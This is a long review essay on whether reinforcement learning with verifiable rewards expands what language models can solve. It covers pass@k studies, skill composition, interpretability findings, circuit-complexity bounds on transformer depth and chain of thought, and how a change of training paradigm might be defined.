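Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 5% of attempts. After RLVR, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average scores for this invented case are:

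| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

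To check whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model, the researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers to two competition problems. These were among the base model's most likely answers. The researchers concluded that the base model's abilities bound what current RLVR can achieve. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that RLVR mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve.

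A more recent study found similar results on a small scale. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, and solved each one within 64 attempts.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every k. But Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning behind rare correct answers by hand, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 hard school problems that the base model had solved. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

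More importantly, an average can hide gains behind losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones, all of which affect the same pass@k score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable.

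Part of that gain could be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Without any further training, it would then have a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts. But when the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

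### Problems the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a much larger jump. They used Manufactoria, a game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of problems, the factory has to accept tapes that contain a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B, an open model, failed all 12,800 attempts at these problems (128 at each of 100 test problems), so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

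Ordinary RLVR failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed, and after this warm-up went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family of problems without being shown a solution. This is strong evidence that RLVR can train a model to solve problems its base model wouldn't solve in any practical number of attempts, though the partial credit was essential.

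Easier problems can play the same role. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing them in helped a model learn a task on which it had never earned a reward. But the choice of easier problems matters. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, practice on recognising colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, while equally difficult practice on reading colours as binary numbers did not.

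### Learning to combine skills

Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it has only used separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name. One removes repeated letters and another removes vowels, so applying both to "hello" gives first "helo" and then "hl". After the model had memorised the functions, they trained it with RLVR on problems that combined two of them, then tested it on functions it had never practised combining.

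Accuracy on combinations of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. RLVR on single functions left both near zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems also left both near zero, with accuracy on combinations of three never exceeding 2.6%. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the base model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

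Training also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before training, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were slips in applying a single function. The skill also carried over to an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must reach a target number from given ones. Accuracy with three numbers was about 17% without the string training and 35% with it, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic arithmetic.

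Several later studies also find that models need training on combined problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked mathematics problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the single skills more than training on single skills improves the combined tasks.

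Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Select and Improve*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols for the numbers. When the model's fine-tuning examples included chains of two problems, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without them, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand) also finds that supervised examples install the ability to combine skills, which RLVR only maintains.

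Differences in design may explain the conflict. The string model started with combinations of two functions, the easiest kind, and the base model already solved a few combined problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RLVR on chains of three to five parts, where a model that has never linked two parts may earn no reward. If so, RLVR can improve a very weak ability to combine parts but can't create that ability in a model that lacks it.

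### Which weights and features change

RLVR seems to change a model's weights only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms, and in some cases as few as 5% of the parameters had changed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 70–95% of parameters stay unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 5–15% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

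But 5% of an eight-billion-parameter model is 400 million parameters, which is 16 times the size of OthelloGPT and leaves ample room for new circuits. The first of these studies also found sparse changes in a model fine-tuned on its own correct answers. The sparsity may therefore come from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, rather than from anything specific to reinforcement learning.

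Du and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small Qwen model at 13 points during RLVR, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Only about ten features changed much, mostly in late layers. Those that grew represented arithmetic operators, the borders of formulas and the starts of new steps.

They then added the directions of these features to the base model's activations. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly more than the 17.5% that RLVR had achieved. However, answers counted as correct only if they were in a set format, and the share in that format had risen from 9.2% to 60.0%. When the researchers ignored the format, accuracy changed only modestly, so the added directions mostly helped the model format answers it could already find.

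After 2,000 more steps of RLVR, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so short experiments can miss slower gains in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also locates the improvement in the model's output probabilities and finds that RLVR does not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Neither result rules out that the model learned to use old features in a new order, which a list of individual features wouldn't show.

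### Making a base model reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility more directly on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction they could add to the base model's activations to push it towards what the reasoning model would write.

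In the final test, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model followed along. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On school mathematics, the largest model trained purely by RLVR scored 97.2%, its base model scored 69.5% and the hybrid scored 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. Average recovery across the four models of this type and three test sets was 76%, although the researchers intervened on only about 5–12% of tokens. Using random directions made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28% on the two pairs they tested.

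The base model could evidently perform most of the steps, and RLVR had mainly taught it when to use them. But the hybrid still needed the reasoning model to make those decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that the decisions are easy. Recovery was also lower on harder problems, at 50–60% for the two larger RLVR models, so training may have added more there.

For models trained by distillation, recovery averaged only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation adds new mechanisms, which would fit the pass@k results. They acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find the right directions.

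In the case of backtracking, fine-tuning connected the behaviour to a representation the base model already had. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes how reasoning models return to an earlier step, test examples and express doubt, while models without reasoning training mostly proceed from one step to the next. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), researchers extracted a direction related to backtracking from a base model. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model.

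More backtracking after RLVR does not by itself indicate a new skill. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, the model had learned to match methods to problems, so its use of one method rose in exact proportion to the share of training problems that suited it.

### Familiar steps and new proofs

These studies suggest that RLVR mostly selects, strengthens and connects abilities that are already in the model. Choosing and ordering familiar steps can itself be a new ability, so this doesn't imply that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve.

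Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by showing that no finite list contains them all. Multiplying the primes on any such list and adding one gives a number whose prime factors aren't on the list, because dividing it by any listed prime leaves a remainder of one. Anyone who knows what a prime is can follow each step, yet most people would never find the proof. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes proof writing as choosing relevant lemmas and putting them in a valid order.

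Reinforcement learning can also bring new problems within a model's reach just by making the steps it can already do more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success decays exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. If a solution takes 200 steps and each succeeds independently 90% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time.

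A claim that the base model could already solve a problem needs to specify the number of attempts. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their base models having succeeded within about 1,000 attempts. That standard is fair for the problems they tested, but it can't be extended to problems that would take the base model a billion attempts.

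RLVR therefore moves the question from the third premise of the argument about limits to the fourth. Even if RLVR adds few new circuits, it changes how the model chains circuits together, and the fourth premise has to hold for every way of chaining them.

### How selection could run out

Selection should fail when a solution needs a step that the base model practically never takes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a small example of this. Some of their problems ask for an unknown starting number. For example, adding 3 and then 1 to a number gives 3 modulo 11. Working backwards gives 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Working forwards means setting up and solving an equation, which was much harder for the model on long problems.

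The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on examples of working forward and another on a mixture of both methods, then trained each with RLVR on longer problems. The table shows accuracy on the problems with an unknown starting number.

| Fine-tuning examples | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Forward and backward | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The same network could learn from examples to work backwards, but it did not learn the method in up to 1,000 steps of RLVR. This failure reflects a limit of learning, at least for this small model and amount of training.

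Sun and colleagues found similar gaps. Their partial credit failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where the model never produced a complete solution. In another task, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RLVR, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined separately practised features, such as gravity and a moving box, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding conditions under which a ball's path repeats perfectly. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics. However, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RLVR carried over to arithmetic expressions of shapes that a model had not seen in training, though some shapes remained difficult.

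Harder problems can also cause training to select lucky guesses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a model that answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. The answer was correct, so training reinforced the guess. When real solutions are very rare, lucky guesses make up a larger share of what the model learns from. Training on a single problem of this kind often made the model worse at other problems.

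To show that selection has a limit that matters for scaling, researchers would need a task whose individual steps the base model performs reliably, and which it can learn from worked solutions. RLVR would then have to keep failing at the task as they increased model size, training length and partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sensibly defines success as solving previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts. If failures declined steadily with more training, the limit would be one of efficiency. A constant failure rate would be better evidence for a limit of learning, but only over a long range, because the Manufactoria run would also have looked flat if it had been stopped 400 steps after the warm-up.

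## Serial depth: what one pass can compute and what chaining steps adds

The fourth premise of the argument for a limit is that shallow circuits cannot produce some capability X, no matter how many a model has or how it chains them. The most precise version of this claim comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. It gives a tight bound on what a single forward pass can compute and a much looser one on what a long chain of passes can compute. Both are bounds on expressivity.

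### Circuits of fixed depth

In complexity theory, a circuit is a diagram of logic gates without loops. Interpretability researchers use the word differently, for parts they find in trained networks. The depth of a logic circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

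A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the circuit depth is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems outside TC0 in one pass. They assume that the number of bits in each activation grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, and current models typically use 16 or fewer.

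The proof replaces the network with gates, one layer at a time. The difficult part is attention, which adds up values from as many as n positions, but threshold circuits can add n such numbers in constant depth. If that addition has depth s, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2s) × d

For the 32 layers of Llama3-8B, this is 291 + 64s. The input length doesn't appear in the formula, so the same depth has to be enough for ten tokens and for a million.

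This is only an upper bound, and TC0 includes many computations, such as multiplying two n-digit numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model might fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single pass.

### Five cups

The standard example of a task that seems to lie outside TC0 is keeping track of five items while someone rearranges them. Take five cups in a row, A B C D E. Swapping the first two and then the second and third gives B C A D E. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E. The order of numbers doesn't affect their sum, however, so a circuit can compute a running total from counts of how often each number occurs.

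In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains all of TC0. Barrington represented "true" as a certain rearrangement of the cups and "false" as leaving them alone. His construction for "A and B" performs A's rearrangement, performs B's, undoes A's and then undoes B's. If both are true, the cups end up in a new order, but if either is false, the other's moves cancel and the cups end up where they started.

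With five cups, one can choose the rearrangements so that this new order again works as a "true", and the trick can repeat inside itself. Each level of gates makes the sequence up to four times as long, so a formula of depth log₂ n becomes a sequence of at most

4^(log₂ n) = n²

moves. With four cups or fewer, nesting the trick deeply enough always returns the cups to where they began, and constant-depth circuits can track them.

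If a constant-depth circuit could track five cups through any number of moves, it could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they aren't. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long sequences in a single pass, however it is trained.

The bound is less informative about short or easy inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) calculates how often a shallow circuit could be right. If the moves are random, the circuit can count those that amount to an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements, and then guess among the other 60. But if nearly all the moves leave the cups where they are, a shallow circuit can be right almost every time. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) points out that the bound concerns inputs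 of unlimited length, so it can't establish why a model made errors on a particular test.

### Whether the classes really differ

As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that TC0 and NC1 are different, although AI systems had settled many related questions in the preceding weeks. *Applicative theories can count*, a November 2026 paper on logical descriptions of these classes, states that TC0 is contained in NC1 but leaves open whether the containment is strict.

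The most relevant new result, the proof of VP ≠ VNP, shows that some polynomials are hard to compute by addition and multiplication. But circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary ones, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) and neighbouring posts on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof therefore provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

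A proof that the classes differ still looks far off. It would have to show that NC1 contains a problem that no constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, even with n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰ gates. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the best lower bound for depth-three circuits with moderate-sized weights is about n^1.5 gates, ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly a million gates for 10,000 inputs.

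The conjecture could also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had a similar standing until October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short conditions, takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic then published algorithms that need only

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It had sceptics all along. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it in public, told AFP in an interview that The Standard published that the news felt like vindication. A clever enough constant-depth method for five cups would overturn the belief about TC0 in the same way.

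The algorithms also refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which some proofs about transformers assumed. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles et al., 2022) and *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) used it to show that no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time in general. Those proofs are about the time needed to compute attention. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is about what a transformer can compute, and it doesn't depend on those proofs or on SETH.

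Some of the arguments for quadratic time may still hold under another assumption. They use the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of n binary vectors contain a pair with no 1 in the same place. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that SETH no longer supports the conjecture that this takes nearly n² steps, but that the conjecture is still open.

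### Stronger than it sounds

Researchers can prove very little about what the constant-depth class TC0 cannot compute. In Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), Fortnow considers the nonuniform version, in which each input length may have its own circuit and no short program has to generate them all. He compares these circuits to trained networks, whose weights come from a long computation done beforehand. As of October 2025, nobody could prove that nonuniform TC0 fails to contain even NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions can take exponential time just to check.

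Fortnow would be extremely surprised if shallow circuits could solve all of NEXP, or even every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. But he argues that theorists expected little of these circuits, which have turned out to be far more powerful in AI. So a network's membership in TC0 is a poor reason to think it can only do simple tasks. To establish a limit this way, one has to name a task and show that it lies outside TC0.

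### More layers

The theorem holds the number of layers fixed while the input grows. If the number of layers can grow too, tracking five cups becomes much easier. A circuit can combine the first and second moves into one rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, all at the same time, and then combine the results in pairs the same way. Each combination is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, and each round halves the number of rearrangements left. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses this balanced tree of combinations to show that the task needs only logarithmic depth in the number of moves.

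A thousand moves take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If a network could do one round per layer, 32 layers would be enough for about four billion moves. If each round took four layers, 32 layers would be enough for only 256 moves, but 96 layers would be enough for about 16 million. A deep model could therefore have enough layers for this task on inputs of realistic length, even if TC0 and NC1 differ.

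Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. Suppose a model has to work out whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. If every rule has one condition ("if A, then B"), this is the same as finding a route through a graph, and merging routes doubles the distance covered in each round, as in the small transformers that learned to search. If rules can have two conditions ("if A and B, then C"), a conclusion may depend on two earlier ones, each of which depends on two more, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. This version of the problem is among the hardest in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length.

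The table shows how many rounds of parallel work the simplest methods need, in the worst case.

| Task | 1,000 numbers, moves or rules | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Running total modulo 10 | a fixed number | the same number |
| Tracking five cups | 10 | 20 |
| Rules with two conditions | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |

In the last row, a single pass does seem to run out of layers. A reader of Fortnow's post objected that each new frontier model has more layers than the one before, so constant depth is the wrong assumption. Fortnow replied that he had the impression networks had recently been getting shallower and wider, which makes them more efficient to train in parallel, and that "shallow" still means hundreds of layers. Hundreds of layers are plenty for a problem that needs 20 rounds but far too few for one that needs a million, and no plausible growth in the number of layers will close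 that gap.

### What written steps add

A model that writes tokens and reads them back doesn't have to finish a computation within a fixed number of layers. In the cups example, it can write down the new order after each move. Each forward pass then has to apply only one move to the order already in the text, so a thousand moves take a thousand short steps.

The general result is in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal. It compares written steps with the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Let TIME(t) be the problems that such a machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) those that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens, where t is at least the input length n. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

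TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The first part says that a transformer can imitate the machine at a cost of about one token per step. Roughly speaking, each token records what the machine wrote and where it moved, and a later pass finds the current symbol at any place by looking back for the last time the machine wrote there. The second part says that an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in turn. This is slower because every new token attends to all the earlier ones, so t tokens require about

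1 + 2 + … + t ≈ t² / 2

comparisons.

If t can be any power of n, both ends of the formula describe P. Transformers that can write a polynomial number of tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P, including the problem about rules with two conditions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that they can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited.

This comes close to refuting the fourth premise, at least as a claim about expressivity. The phrase "however they are chained" includes chains of any length, and if the chain can be that long, then for each computable task some setting of the weights succeeds. Keeping the premise requires either limiting the length of the chain or claiming that training won't find the right weights.

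Limiting the length does produce limits. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that every budget of tokens leaves some problems out of reach which a slightly larger budget would allow. A rough version follows from the earlier bounds. Since t² + n² is at most about t² here, t³ covers it with room for the logarithmic factors, and so

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊆ CoT(t³) ⊆ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹)

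By a theorem from the 1960s, Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³. It follows that some problem needs more than about t tokens but no more than about t⁹. Le and colleagues lower the exponent from 9 to anything above 1 by padding inputs with meaningless symbols. Unlike the separation of TC0 from NC1, the result needs no unproved assumption. But ordinary computers have the same kind of limit, so this limit is no reason to look for a different paradigm.

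The number of tokens that chained steps require is a better reason to doubt scaling. A method that takes n³ steps needs a billion tokens for an input of length 1,000, and Merrill and Sabharwal describe a polynomial number of passes through a large model as probably intractable in practice. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* imagines an industry that sorts lists by insertion, a method whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. Sceptics repeatedly name a length that the method will never sort, and they are wrong because insertion sort works on any list. They would be right to say that it wastes a great deal of money, since sorting a million items takes on the order of 10¹² steps, while a better algorithm takes about 2 × 10⁷.

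The theorems also assume weights constructed for the purpose, which execute every step perfectly. Trained models make mistakes, as the tests with column-by-column addition showed. A model with tools can avoid part of this problem by writing a short program and letting a computer run the million steps.

### Seventeen bits at a time

A different objection to chains of thought is that tokens carry too little information. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows at most

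log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6

bits per token. The vector from which the model chooses that token has 4,096 numbers in Llama3-8B, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, about 4,000 times as much. On this account, a chain of thought resembles a long row of people, each of whom hears what the others have said so far, thinks for a moment and adds one word. Deliberate search would be very awkward to organise in this way, because whoever takes over has to reconstruct the whole situation from the words.

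The analogy leaves out attention. In every layer, the model can use the keys and values it computed at earlier positions, so intermediate results that it never wrote down can still influence what it writes next. For each token, Llama3-8B stores 2,048 key and value numbers per layer, or about a million bits across its 32 layers.

But these internal states can only pass upwards through the layers, which is also why OthelloGPT can't update its board move by move. A result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as a token, which then goes through all the layers again. So attention gives a model a large memory, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of steps. Meaningless filler tokens don't lengthen it either, since each goes through the same number of layers, although they do allow more parallel computation.

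How much the narrow channel matters depends on what has to go through it. The order of five cups takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, so a single token could hold it. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each, which makes

64 × log₂ 3 ≈ 101

bits, or at least seven tokens. Real text would use more, because people and models don't write in an optimal code. This makes tracking a game in writing slower, by a factor that anyone can estimate, but it doesn't make it impossible. The objection has more force for states that are hard to put into words at all, such as a vague sense that a line of attack is promising. Nobody has a good measure of how much of a model's useful thinking is like that. Architectures that loop internal vectors back to the bottom would remove the bottleneck.

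### How many steps models take silently

The theorems show what some setting of the weights could do. To study how many steps trained models actually chain in one pass, researchers usually ask them questions that combine several familiar facts.

Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes the best-known circuit of this kind, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning and partly relying on an association.

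Later models can do somewhat more. The J-space experiments found Claude Opus 4.5 computing three arithmetic results one after another in successive layers. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions that chain together general knowledge facts, without letting them write out any reasoning. A two-step question might be "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" (he died at 86, and element 86 is radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly and 34% of the three-step ones. GPT-4, from 2023, got about 10% of the two-step questions right. On four-step questions, all the models were at or near chance.

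Three or four steps are few for a network with dozens of layers. One reason is where the network stores its facts. To answer the question about Dallas, the layers that store the capital of Texas have to come after the layers that identify the state. A model that stores a fact only in its early layers can use it for the first step but not for later ones. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found evidence of this problem. Models often identified the intermediate item after the layers that held the next fact had already run, and copying the activation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected many of the wrong answers.

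Writing down the intermediate answer has the same effect without any intervention. Once "Texas" is in the text, it enters at the first layer, and the model can retrieve any fact it has stored about Texas. A chain of thought therefore reduces the storage needed as well as the depth, because a model that doesn't write out its steps needs copies of the same fact at several depths. This duplication makes long chains of unwritten steps harder to learn, even where the architecture allows them.

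### Unused depth

Another explanation is that models don't use most of their layers for successive steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), mainly on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Layers in the second half of the network changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half, and skipping one of them had much less effect on later computation. The researchers also found no sign that questions with more steps drew on deeper layers, as they should have if the models used extra layers to combine partial results.

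They also compared shallow and deep models directly by fitting linear maps from the activations of one to those of the other. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of the shallow network corresponded to the middle of the deep one. The deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers and make finer adjustments in each. This agrees with *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, which describes most layers as doing much the same thing.

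This doesn't mean that much of the network is idle. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a model's internal connections one must keep to reproduce its full set of predicted probabilities, using 5,000 short Wikipedia passages and 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. In OLMo2-7B, about 30% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token. But the error across all the probabilities fell roughly linearly with the number of connections kept, with no point at which the rest became superfluous. Rare words needed more of the network, and longer contexts often needed less.

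Dense computation can still be shallow, because the number of connections doesn't show whether they work in parallel or in sequence. The two studies are compatible if models do much of their work in parallel and little in long chains. That would fit the premise that known circuits are shallow, and it would suggest a limit of learning, since the models have enough layers for longer chains but training doesn't use them that way. Predicting ordinary text may seldom benefit from longer chains. The transformers trained to search graphs also failed at longer searches until their training data contained enough of them.

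The models in these depth studies are fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier. More recent models solve increasingly hard problems without visible reasoning, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Newer models may be running longer silent chains, or they may have learned more intermediate results outright, so that a question that took an older model three steps now takes one. Repeating the layer comparisons on the newer models would help distinguish between these explanations.

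## What would count as a change of paradigm

Even if a sound argument showed that the current training paradigm can't reach some capability, developers wouldn't know what to build instead, because the paradigm has several parts and any of them could cause the limit.

### Four parts that could change

Developers could change the architecture, for example by running the same layers several times before the network produces a token. They could change the training objective so that a model learns to predict the effects of an action instead of the next token. The data could come from a robot's movements or games a program has played instead of human-written text. A model could also keep learning during use, whereas the parameters of today's models stay fixed after training.

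A model's architecture, objective and training data can change separately. Leela's chess network is a transformer that learned from games, so it shares its architecture with language models but not its objective or data. A looped language model has a new architecture but learns from ordinary text with the usual objective.

### Was RLVR a new paradigm?

RLVR kept the architecture but added a new objective and drew its data from the model's own attempts. Those are two of the four changes, which is more than some proposed successors would involve. Long chains of thought need none of the four, since the same network writes more before it answers. Yet in theory they made the biggest difference, because they remove the fixed limit on the number of successive steps. Agents with memory are even harder to classify, because they write notes to a file and read them later, so their behaviour changes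 with experience although their parameters don't.

Well-informed people disagree about what counts as a new paradigm. The ARC Prize Foundation runs tests, devised by François Chollet, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. In 2024, ARC Prize counted o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, among systems "moving beyond pure deep learning" because it used ideas from program search. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a "new paradigm", on a par with the invention of language models. Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, calls the transformer "dead" in an interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026). She still expects good returns from reinforcement learning and from more computation per answer, both of which belong to the current paradigm as defined here.

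With a boundary this loose, no result could refute the claim of a limit. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its reasoning state between requests.

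Someone who said in April that these games required a new paradigm could defend that claim against the September scores by saying that preserving the reasoning state is the new paradigm. They could give a similar defense after any success. Optimists could also protect their view by describing a successful looped model as a transformer with one more modification and concluding that the old paradigm had been enough.

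The only solution is to define the paradigm before seeing the results. Under the definition used here, a model falls outside the paradigm if it loops its layers, is pretrained with an objective other than next-token prediction, or updates its parameters during use. A model with better notes or a new reward would still fall within it. Someone else could reasonably define the paradigm differently, as long as they also do so beforehand.

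Each alleged limit also has its own proposed remedy:

| Alleged limit | Proposed remedy | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps in a forward pass | Looped or latent reasoning | Architecture |
| Incoherent world models | Predicting the effects of actions | Objective and data |
| Fractured representations | Open-ended search | Objective and search method |
| Little adaptation after training | Learning from experience | Data and learning in use |
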